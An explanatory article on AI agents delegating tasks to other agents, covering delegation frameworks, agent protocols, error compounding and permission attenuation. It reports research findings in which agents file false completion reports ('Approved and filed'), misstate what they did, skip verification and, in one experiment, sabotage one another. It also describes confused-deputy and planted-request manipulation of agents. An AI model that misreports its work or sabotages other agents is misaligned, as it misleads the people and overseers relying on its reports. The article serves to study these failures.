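# Societal risks from AI systems that delegate tasks to other AI systems

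## What it means for AI systems to delegate to other AI systems

An AI agent delegates when it hands part of its work to another agent. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service. Most current agents run on a large language model. Programs have passed work to each other for decades, but an agent that receives a task can interpret a loosely worded request, choose how to meet it, spend money and delegate some of the work again. Companies use delegation between agents inside their own systems, and since 2025 software firms have promoted shared protocols that let agents from different companies delegate to each other.

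### Basic terms

Suppose a small firm wants to send a pallet of goods to Norway. The owner asks the firm's AI assistant, agent A, to arrange the shipment. A has no access to freight carriers, so it hires agent B, which belongs to a freight broker. B can book a truck but does not do customs paperwork, so it hires agent C, from a third company, to fill in the forms.

Delegation here means handing over a task together with some authority to act and some responsibility for the result. The delegator hands over the task and the delegatee takes it on; B is both. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it ultimately acts. A's principal is the firm. B works on the firm's pallet, but its principal is the broker, because the broker runs B and collects the fee. The broker's interests may differ from the firm's. For example, the broker may earn a commission from one carrier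 and not from another.

The sequence from A to B to C is a delegation chain. Chains that share agents, models, tools or markets form a delegation network, for example when many firms use the same broker's agent and many brokers use the same customs agent.

Delegation within a single system usually involves an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task into parts and assigns each part to a subagent. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of subagent delegation, includes a task that results in a spreadsheet and a slide deck about a set of research papers. The benchmark's reference plan uses nine subagents in three waves. In the first wave, one subagent reads the page on survey method and another searches the local collection of papers, and neither has permission to change anything. In the second, five subagents read one paper each and return short records. In the third, two subagents have permission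 to write, and they edit the spreadsheet and the slides at the same time.

Delegation gives the receiving system discretion that an ordinary software call does not. When system A looks up a postcode, the input determines what the address service returns. When A asks system B to get a pallet to Oslo by Friday for under €900, B picks the carrier, commits the firm's money and decides whether to bring in system C. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes much the same distinction and normally reserves the word "delegation" for tasks more complex than a system subroutine would handle. The distinction is not sharp, because an agent can sit behind an interface that looks like a plain tool, and the caller may then delegate a task without knowing it.

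### Counting people and counting AI systems

An older vocabulary comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a report on how technical research might reduce the risk of human extinction from future AI. The report classifies delegation by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, and always names the humans first. A stakeholder can be a person, or an institution so well organised internally that an AI system can treat it as one person, so the small firm would count as one stakeholder.

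- Single/single delegation runs from one human stakeholder to one AI system, as when the firm gives A the job.
- Single/multi delegation runs from one stakeholder to several systems. The firm might use one agent for shipping and another for its accounts.
- Multi/single delegation runs from several stakeholders to one system. Three neighbouring firms might share a booking agent, which then has to deal with their conflicting wishes.
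- Multi/multi delegation runs from several stakeholders to several systems.

"Multi/multi" therefore means many people and many AI systems, whether or not those systems delegate to one another. The shipment is a multi/multi case because it involves three companies and three agents, and it would still be one if the agents never exchanged a message. Critch and Krueger deliberately treat humans as "the primary seat of agency" so that their arguments do not depend on an AI system having a perspective of its own. Their four cases leave out the links created when one AI system delegates to another. In the shipment, each company delegates to its own agent, which makes three links, and the handovers from A to B and from B to C add two more.

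The count also depends on how one defines the boundary of a system. An orchestrator with nine subagents could count as ten AI systems or as one composite system, and Critch and Krueger accept that both views may be useful.

Critch and Krueger expect single/single arrangements, in which one stakeholder controls one AI system, to be short-lived for any powerful system. The number of stakeholders will grow because outsiders will want a share of control and the creators may disagree about what to do with the system. There will also be more systems, since the creators can earn money by selling copies and rival groups have reason to reproduce what the system does. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. They were writing about hypothetical systems far more powerful than those of 2020, but the commercial incentives they list also apply to an AI freight agent. Their report helped start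 a separate argument about whether researchers should prepare for the multi/multi case, with many stakeholders and many systems, before it arrives.

### The Google DeepMind framework

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed account of what AI-to-AI delegation ought to involve. They argue that existing multi-agent systems split tasks by fixed rules of thumb and cope badly when something changes or fails. They define "intelligent delegation" as a series of decisions that assign tasks and transfer authority, responsibility and accountability from one party to another. Under this definition, the parties also need clear roles and limits, a clear statement of what the delegator wants, and some means of trusting each other. Either party can be a person or an AI system, so the definition includes an AI system assigning work to a person.

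The framework lists eleven properties of a task that affect how to delegate it, including its duration, its cost and how much private context it needs. It relies mainly on three of the eleven.

Criticality is how bad the consequences are if the task goes wrong. A late pallet of medicine may be much worse than a late pallet of garden chairs. Reversibility is how far one can undo the effects. B can throw away a draft booking, but a customs declaration that C has filed is already with the authorities. What should happen after a failure depends on both properties. If the step is reversible, the delegator can automatically give the work to someone else, but if it is irreversible and highly critical, the process should stop at once or a human should step in.

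Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to check the result. Under the framework's rule of "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If there is none, the agent keeps splitting the task until each piece fits an available check, such as an automated test. For C's forms, this might mean separating the arithmetic on weights and values, which software can check, from the choice of tariff code, which may need an expert.

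The splitting probably does not always reach an end. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that automatic checks are strongest where the result is a database field, a test result or a transaction receipt, and that goals such as treating a person fairly do not generally reduce to a single test. Such goals need several kinds of check, with human judgment for what remains. Tomašev and colleagues concede part of this. For subjective work, they fall back on dispute procedures in which money is held as a bond and a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on the case.

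The framework as a whole rests on five requirements.

| Requirement | What it asks for | In the shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic assessment | The delegator looks at a delegatee's present state, such as its workload, budget and own subcontractors, and not only at a reputation score. | A checks that B has capacity this week and asks whom B uses for customs. |
| Adaptive execution | The delegator can change delegatees partway through a task. | B replaces C when the forms are late. |
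| Structural transparency | Records let an auditor trace a success or failure to its source and tell incompetence from malice. | Logs show whether B sent the wrong weight or C mistyped it. |
| Scalable market coordination | Large numbers of agents can advertise tasks and bid for them, with reputation systems to support trust. | Several brokers' agents bid for the pallet. |
| Systemic resilience | Agents have fixed roles and limited permissions, and the network does not lean on too few delegatees. | The firm can still ship if C's operator goes offline. |

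Transparency is hardest to achieve in a chain, where A delegates to B and B delegates to C. A has no contract with C, and B may withhold C's identity from A. The proposed solution is attestation, in which B checks C's work, signs a statement about it and sends that statement to A with its own results. A then has to check both B's work and whether B checked C's properly, so the method depends on B's ability to check work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent third party could certify that ability. They also propose privilege attenuation, which means that each agent passes on only the permissions a subtask needs.

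This procedure takes time and computing power, so under the framework an agent should skip it and do the task directly if the task is short, predictable and unimportant.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal and reports no experiments. Other papers have begun to build on it. *AESP* (2026), a design for an economic protocol between agents, turns parts of the framework into a policy engine with eight fixed checks and a queue for human review, and proposes experiments to test two hypotheses. *DelegateEval* (2026) extends contract-first decomposition to the evaluation of whole platforms. Neither paper tests the full framework, and there appears to be no published comparison showing that agents fail less often when they follow it.

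### Protocols between agents

Most of the discussion focuses on two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives an agent a uniform way to reach tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, gives one agent a uniform way to request work from another. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) identifies opaque execution as A2A's key design choice, meaning that the two agents exchange tasks, progress updates and results without revealing their internal workings. This suits companies that want to keep their methods private, but it also means that the delegating agent sees little of how the other agent reached its answer.

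An A2A handover begins with an agent card, a structured file in which an organisation describes what its agent can do and how to reach it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes the steps that follow. Agent A gets the addresses of candidate agents and fetches their cards. It adds the descriptive text from the cards to its language model's context and uses that text to decide whether to use agent B. If it chooses B, B does the work and returns the result. Nobody at the firm has to read the card. Version 1.0 of the protocol, from March 2026, lets a publisher sign a card, but the signature only shows who issued it, so the card's claims may still be false.

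Both standards fall short of the Google DeepMind framework. Tomašev and colleagues, writing before version 1.0 of A2A came out, note that MCP has no layer of rules about who may use a tool for what, and that an agent using A2A would accept a task marked "completed" without further verification. Two newer protocols cover commerce. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a principal sign a mandate that authorises an agent to spend, which can cap the loss if a task fails, but it does not check the quality of the work. The Universal Commerce Protocol standardises how agents find products and check out.

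### How far the practice has gone

An agent with a subtask can do it alone, give it to a subagent whose abilities it knows, give it to an outside agent it already trusts, or give it to an agent it doesn't know. Tomašev and colleagues list these options because each has a different cost and degree of confidence. The options are also a convenient way to sort the figures for 2026, which become sparser as the agents become less familiar.

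Delegation inside one company is common, although the available numbers are an imperfect measure of it. In a survey published by Anthropic, which sells AI agents, 57% of organisations said they deploy agents for work with several stages, and 16% had agents in processes that span several teams. However, work with several stages may involve only one agent. Coding is the most familiar setting for delegation. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, lets a main agent start subagents with separate instructions and working memory.

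The AI laboratories report heavier use. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the same figure as more than three days of research output. This is a stronger claim, because an agent can run for a day without producing a day's worth of results. OpenAI's September 2026 post warns that its data on coding and experiments are easy to measure but can be hard to interpret. The figure also does not distinguish agents started by researchers from agents started by other agents. A researcher with three sessions open is a single/multi case in Critch and Krueger's terms and involves no AI-to-AI delegation.

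Anthropic's best-known demonstration, from April 2026, has a similar ambiguity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company gave nine parallel agents an open-ended AI safety problem and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share findings in a common forum. Over 800 cumulative hours, and for about $18,000, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. This was only one task, and the agents worked as peers rather than as a chain of delegators.

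Delegation between companies that already have a relationship has reached commercial products. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) put the number of organisations supporting the A2A protocol at over 150 in April, up from more than 50 a year earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), from August, reports that Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside apps, so that Celia can hand a long-running task to an app's agent. It also reports that Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone makers' assistants in the same way, so that a user can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. Both foundations promote the standard, and an organisation can support it without using it. Still, the Huawei and WeChat cases involve agents of different companies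 passing work between them under terms their operators settled beforehand.

Open delegation, in which one agent finds another on the internet and delegates a task to it with no prior arrangement, looks rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million registered domains for public A2A agent cards and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. For comparison, *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched eleven kinds of source and confirmed 640 MCP servers in production and reachable from the internet in July 2026. Those servers offer tools and data, and most need not involve a second agent.

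The figure of 310 is probably an undercount. A2A doesn't prescribe a single way to find agents, so a company can list its agent in a private registry or give partners the address directly, and the probe would not detect it in either case. The researchers also excluded any card that lacked one of the eight fields required by version 1.0, which may have left out agents on older versions. Even three or ten times as many agents would be a very small population compared with the publicity about the 150 organisations. A valid card shows only that someone has advertised an agent. The probe could not record how often strangers' agents use it, and neither foundation gives a figure for this.

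## How errors build up when tasks are passed along

When one agent passes part of a task to another, the instruction may leave out a condition, and the report that comes back may be false and go unchecked. Delegation can also improve a result, since several agents can search in parallel and one can catch another's mistakes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show both effects, but the measured size of each depends heavily on what the researchers compare a team of agents with.

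### One handoff, step by step

Two collections of recorded runs give the most detail on where handoffs go wrong. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,642 traces (full logs of runs) from seven open-source systems in which agents work as a team. The teams wrote software, solved maths problems and did general assistant tasks, mostly using GPT-4-series models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six experts read 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 reached 94% accuracy against the experts' labels on a test sample, then labelled the full set. The seven systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks.

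*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) used much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, in more than 2,500 runs. Each agent worked for a different principal in its own sealed environment and could not see the others' files. The researchers describe 20 kinds of failure but make no claim about how often each occurs, partly because they could not fully separate a model's effect from that of the software around it.

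A handoff has six steps. The delegator splits the task and writes an instruction, the delegatee does the work and reports back, and the delegator checks the report and combines it with the rest of the work.

Splitting a task badly creates unnecessary work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a planning test based on Minecraft. A single agent built a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. An orchestrator split the same job among three subagents, assigning one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Agents also fail to delegate when they should. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, lead agents often had a directory of other agents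 but contacted none of them. They contacted another agent mainly when the task named that agent as the holder of a missing document.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that delegators dropped, narrowed or broadened the principal's limits, such as price ceilings and approval requirements. In the shipment example, if the owner sets a limit of €900 and agent A asks B only for delivery by Friday, B can do exactly what A asked and still overspend. Tomašev and colleagues expect a delegator to make vague requests when it misjudges what the delegatee knows, and say that an agent trained to follow instructions may be reluctant to object. In Cemri and colleagues' data, 6.8% of failures were cases where agents went ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking.

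Many failures during the work itself have little to do with delegation. Repeated steps make up 15.7% of the failures in the same data, and disregard for the task's requirements another 11.8%. One user asked for a word game that picks a new word each day without a fixed word bank, and the agents delivered a program with a fixed list. A single agent might have done the same. Since all the traces come from teams, the percentages do not show how many of the failures teamwork caused.

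A false report can do more damage than an honest report of failure, because the next agent builds on it. In a contract negotiation run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record where it should have been. In another run, an agent working on an antitrust case wrote that two documents had not been provided, although it had never contacted the other agents that held them. Agents can also leave essential information out of their reports. Cemri and colleagues describe an agent that knew the required username format but did not tell its supervisor, which did not ask and kept failing to log in.

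Checking is the weakest step in the newer runs. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no trace in which an agent, on its own initiative, checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One lead agent accepted quotations from another agent without opening any of the four sources, and filed its answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". Such checks happened only where the researchers had built them into the procedure, for example as an automatic comparison of two sets of numbers. The older systems often included a checking agent, but many of these agents checked very little. Cemri and colleagues mention a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, although it had bugs and nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

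The delegator can still fail when it combines the parts. Lead agents in the newer runs routinely filed their result before the other agents had replied, more often in larger teams. A combined answer can also look better supported than it is. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that settled on a confident probability even though no later agent had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

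Cemri and colleagues attribute 44% of failures to the design of the system, 32% to misalignment between agents and 24% to poor checking. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these groups to three places where a designer can put a check: the instructions, the handoffs and the criteria for a finished result. Changes there help. In ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, the success rate with the same model rose by 9.4% when the chief executive agent got the final say, and by 15.6% when the program was also checked against the overall goal. The improved system still failed often.

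### The arithmetic of a chain

Even a small failure rate at each step can make a long chain of tasks likely to fail. In a simple model, a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The whole task succeeds with probability p^n. With p = 0.95 and 20 steps, this is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

If a checker is added that catches a share c of the errors, and the agent retries once after each catch, a step can succeed in two ways. Either the first attempt works (p), or it fails (1 − p), the checker catches the error (c), and the retry works (p). The probability of success for one step is therefore p + (1 − p)cp. The table gives the result for p = 0.95, along with two cases in which the checker or the retry works less well than the formula assumes.

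| Arrangement | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95.0% | 36% |
| Checker catches 80% of errors | 98.8% | 79% |
| Checker catches 40% of errors | 96.9% | 53% |
| Checker catches 80%, but a retry works only half the time | 97.0% | 54% |
| Checker catches 80%, but also sends back 10% of good work for one retry | 98.3% | 71% |

A catch rate of 40% is plausible when the checker and the worker run on the same model and share blind spots. An agent that misread an instruction once may well misread it again on a retry, in which case even a good checker helps much less.

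Other assumptions make the formula too pessimistic. A later agent may repair an early mistake, or the mistake may not affect the result. Failures may also cluster in a few hard tasks, so that the steps of one task tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps of a task succeed or fail together, 95% of tasks succeed rather than 36%. The 36% figure illustrates how errors compound and is not a forecast for a real system.

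The formula also applies to a single agent that does all 20 steps. Delegation adds handoffs, which can fail as well. Five handoffs that each succeed 98% of the time would lower the chance of success from 36% to 32%. But each handoff is also a natural place to check the work, and good enough checks make the chain more reliable than the single agent.

Published measurements of the catch rate, c, are hard to find. The closest are from Kim and colleagues, who report that teams in which agents check one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. In the formula, a catch rate of 0.4 removes 38% of the failures at each step, and a rate of 0.8 removes 76%. The comparison is inexact because the study counted factual errors in answers rather than failed steps, but it gives no support for assuming a catch rate as high as 0.8.

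### Teams compared with single agents

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, directly tested whether teams of agents do better than single agents. They ran 260 combinations of model, test and team structure, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, the agents in a decentralised team debate, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and debate. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total budget of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

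| Test | Success of single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
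| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Minecraft planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

The average change over all the tests and team structures was −0.3%, but results varied widely by task. Financial analysis splits well because one subagent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, which gives the orchestrator more material than a single agent would have gathered in the same number of turns. Planning in Minecraft is hard to divide because each move depends on the one before, and under a fixed budget every message between agents leaves fewer tokens for planning.

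An orchestrator also changes the kinds of error that agents make. Single agents left out facts established earlier at rates between 15.8% and 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

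Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The table has exceptions on both sides of that threshold. Above it, the best team still gained a little on office tasks, and below it, most of the expected benefit did not appear on command-line tasks. The statistical support is also limited, because the threshold comes from a regression interaction that they treat as a directional pattern, not a confirmed effect, once they allow for having only six tests. If the pattern holds, stronger models will leave less room for teams to improve results on any given task, though people will also give those models harder tasks.

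The same study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the token logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, and in the regression the amplification measure had no significant effect on success by itself. The main experiments used at most four agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a bound on how much more often such teams can fail. If n agents each work on one part, each errs independently with probability p, and one surviving error spoils the result, the team fails with probability at most np, or n times as often as one agent on one part. Under these assumptions, the ratio of failure rates for four agents could not exceed four, which is below both amplification figures.

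### The question of equal budgets

The number of model calls matters because a team usually makes more of them than a single agent does, and extra calls help even when the agents never communicate. The simplest way to use extra calls is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. A fair test of teamwork has to compare the team with a method like this.

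Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, applied this standard to nine published studies. Teams had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared against repeated sampling. Against baselines with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the teams did worse on average in eight of the nine studies, and their overall mean was about four percentage points below the baseline. One of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how comparing with a single answer can make debate look helpful. Over 14 pairs of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five answers given before any debate 74.7%.

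Other studies from 2026 had mostly similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents match or beat teams with the same allowance of reasoning tokens on questions that require linking several facts. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that teams designed by software did worse than self-consistency while costing up to ten times as much. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of planner, executor and critic scored 1.5 percentage points above one agent, a difference easily explained by chance, and a version with two to three times the computation only matched the single agent.

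There is also evidence that communication between models can improve accuracy. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that, with comparable computation, debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than self-consistency on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and a method that passes answers through layers of different models scored 2.7 points higher. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debate on the same test with an open-weight model and found that it lowered the score by 1.5 points. For questions of this kind, communication seems to change scores by a few points in either direction.

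If every agent receives the same text, their messages cannot contain information about the answer that the text lacks, which is a theoretical reason not to expect more from discussion. Discussion can still help by making the agents reason for longer, but it can also lead them to abandon correct answers. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that discussion then lowers average accuracy whenever accuracy starts above a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%, so discussion makes a group that starts at 80% less accurate. The result assumes that a and b stay constant however many agents are right, which is probably untrue of real groups.

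Most of these experiments gave every agent the same material and asked questions with known answers. But delegation is often useful because there is too much material for one agent, or because no single agent has access to all of it. Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when a single agent can no longer make good use of everything in its working memory. The case for delegation is therefore stronger when the information starts out divided, provided that the agents can combine it.

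### Putting divided information together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a direct test of this ability, called a hidden profile, which psychologists first used on people. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and voted on which to choose. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and these private facts together favoured the better one.

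Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, over 400 trials. Groups of the other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36% of trials, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. These groups did worse than chance (50%) because the shared facts favored the worse option and the private facts either stayed private or didn't change anyone's mind. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi saw a similar result with an open-weight model, whose groups scored below random guessing among four options. An orchestrator that gives each subagent a different set of documents creates the same situation whenever the decisive fact is in only one set.

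An agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenting report also becomes easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts gave it overlapping reports about that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could identify the liar by comparing the reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%.

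Newer models did better in this test, which is compatible with the agents' failure to check claims in the runs of Shekkizhar and colleagues because the tasks differ. The listener only had to notice that reports already in front of it disagreed. The agents in the other study would have had to suspect a claim that looked fine and go back to the source. A model could get much better at noticing disagreements and still never check a plausible claim against its source.

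### Separate work and shared work

In Anthropic's experiments, agents succeeded most clearly at a job they could do in parallel. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to parts of the same code. With the Mythos Preview model, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for the independent agents.

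The swarm found about thirteen times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used 27 million tokens to their 6.5 million, so it found about three times as many per token. The swarm could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within the core directories, and roughly half of the swarm's findings lay outside those directories. Inside them, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. Agents with a forum and a free choice of where to look therefore found many flaws that the other method missed, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the forum from that of the free choice. The model also mattered, since a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

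The p^n formula hardly applies to this job, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil another agent's finding. In Anthropic's second experiment, the agents depended on one another much more. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Some swarms could organise themselves, some had fixed roles, and others had one agent acting as chief executive who assigned the work. How the swarms were organised made little difference. All the games were bad, with nearly incomprehensible interfaces and a speed unsuited to people.

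The swarms differed in how they handled the shared code. Programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which take effect once someone merges them. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent stayed in its own files and so avoided the difficulty of working together. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with real work on shared files, and it still produced a bad game. The agents in these swarms had a common goal, whereas Claude agents with conflicting instructions sabotaged one another in a separate experiment.

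### Delegating only what can be checked

A merge rate is easy to measure but doesn't show much about whether a game is good. Under contract-first decomposition, a rule from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent should split a task until every part can be checked. The aim is to delegate only work whose results someone can measure properly. This adds steps in order to catch a larger share of the errors at each one.

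Splitting a task into parts that can be checked improves the success rate only if the checks catch enough errors. Suppose a task succeeds 90% of the time and nobody can check the result. The delegator splits it into four parts, each of which succeeds 95% of the time and can be retried once if a check catches an error. If the checks catch 80% of errors, all four parts succeed 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the undivided task. If the checks catch only 40%, the success rate falls to 88%. The checks must catch about half of the errors to match the original 90%, and this calculation leaves out the extra work of checking the parts and handing them off.

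The rule works best for tasks such as mathematical proofs and code with a formal specification, where a program can confirm the result and the delegator does not need to trust the delegatee. It also requires the delegator to write down, before work starts, what counts as success, how often the delegatee must report and what resources it may use. This should help prevent the loss of conditions that Shekkizhar and colleagues found. In the shipment example, the contract with B would include the €900 limit, and a program could check the booking against it before any money moved.

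Some work can be checked only with a lot of effort. Verifying a piece of open-ended research may mean repeating much of it, so delegating it saves little work. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such tasks need either a delegatee with a strong record or intensive supervision. Other work, such as their example of designing a logo, has no fixed standard of success, so a person has to say what they like, look at a draft and give more feedback. Splitting the logo into colour, shape and lettering gives smaller tasks that are just as subjective.

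Splitting a task can also move an error to a place that no check covers. Accidents can arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out, so testing the parts cannot replace testing the whole. The larger of the two improvements in ChatDev came from checking the finished program against its purpose. When the purpose is hard to turn into a test, a person has to do that check. Tomašev and colleagues note that people become unreliable at spotting errors when they read long reasoning logs and switch between many tasks. Human reviewers therefore also catch only some of the errors, and probably a smaller share as the amount of delegated work grows.

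## How permissions and instructions pass from agent to agent

To act for someone else, a delegatee needs access as well as an instruction. It may need data, a spending limit and a credential, a digital key that other systems accept as proof of what its holder may do. In the shipment example, agent B cannot book a truck without a delivery address and some money, and agent C cannot file the customs form unless the customs system accepts it as acting for the firm. The delegator has to decide how much access to give, and the delegatee has to judge, often with little information, whether a request reflects what the principal wants.

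### Requests that look legitimate

When agent A passes a task to agent B, B sees A's message but not what the owner told A. The message may leave out a condition, or A may have misunderstood the owner. An outsider may have tampered with A's instructions or be posing as A. B often cannot tell these cases apart. A language model takes in instructions, documents and other agents' replies as text in the same working memory, and a false claim of authority can look identical to a true one.

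Agents also seem inclined to believe such claims. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that receiving agents "tend to assume upstream requests are sanctioned", where "upstream" means further up the delegation chain. The researchers, from Australia's Gradient Institute, prepared the analysis for the Australian government. They attribute the tendency to training, which generally does not teach models to question the authority of whoever sends them a prompt. They do not measure how often agents make this assumption, so the claim is best read as an expert judgment, informed by published research and conversations with companies that use agents.

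Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem using the term "zone of indifference". In research on human organisations, it means the range of orders that an employee who accepts a manager's authority carries out without thinking about them. For current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of the zone, and the system complies with any request that breaks no hard rule. Suppose A tells B to send the pallet to a different warehouse. No rule forbids this, but a human broker who knew the firm might phone to ask why. B passes the new address to C, which has even less reason to question it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is odd enough to check with the delegator or a human. It is hard to decide how odd a request should be before an agent checks it, because an agent that queries every new address saves its principal little work.

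A "confused deputy" is a party that someone tricks into misusing its valid permissions. The term comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. In the shipment, B has no access to the firm's address book, but it could ask A for the full customer list "to complete the customs paperwork". If A sends the list, the address book's access controls register only a permitted read by A. B might be dishonest, or it might be repeating a request that someone planted in a document. A wide zone of indifference makes this failure more likely, because A sends the list without checking why a freight broker needs every customer's address.

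Reid and colleagues also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission starts a subagent that has it and tells the subagent to act. This is possible only in systems where agents can start other agents.

### Passing on only what a task needs

Privilege attenuation limits the damage from such mistakes. Under this rule, an agent may grant only permissions that it holds and that the delegated task needs. If agent A delegates a task to agent B, P_A is the set of permissions A holds, and N_B is the set B's task needs, then B's permissions P_B must satisfy P_B ⊆ P_A ∩ N_B. The same rule applies when B delegates to C, so permissions can only shrink or stay the same along a chain.

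Suppose A is allowed to read the whole address book, spend €5,000 and sign any form for the firm. A carrier quotes €800 for the truck, which is within the owner's limit of €900. B needs one address and €800, and C needs to sign one customs form.

| | Address book | Money | Forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every entry | €5,000 | Can sign any form |
| B | One address | €800 | Can pass on the right to sign one form |
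| C | No access | None | Can sign one form |
| C with A's full rights | Every entry | €5,000 | Can sign any form |

With A's full rights, C could copy every customer's address, run up €5,000 in bills and sign contracts or customs declarations for other goods in the firm's name. C could do this harm without being hostile, for example if it misread an instruction or an outsider tricked it. With attenuated rights, the worst C can do with the firm's access is get one form wrong. That mistake can still be costly, and attenuation does not make it less likely.

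B's entry in the last column is complicated because B never signs anything, but under the rule it cannot give C a right it does not have. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what each party may grant to others. B would then hold the right to sign this one form only to pass it on to C. A could instead authorise C directly, but B may not want to reveal which customs agent it uses.

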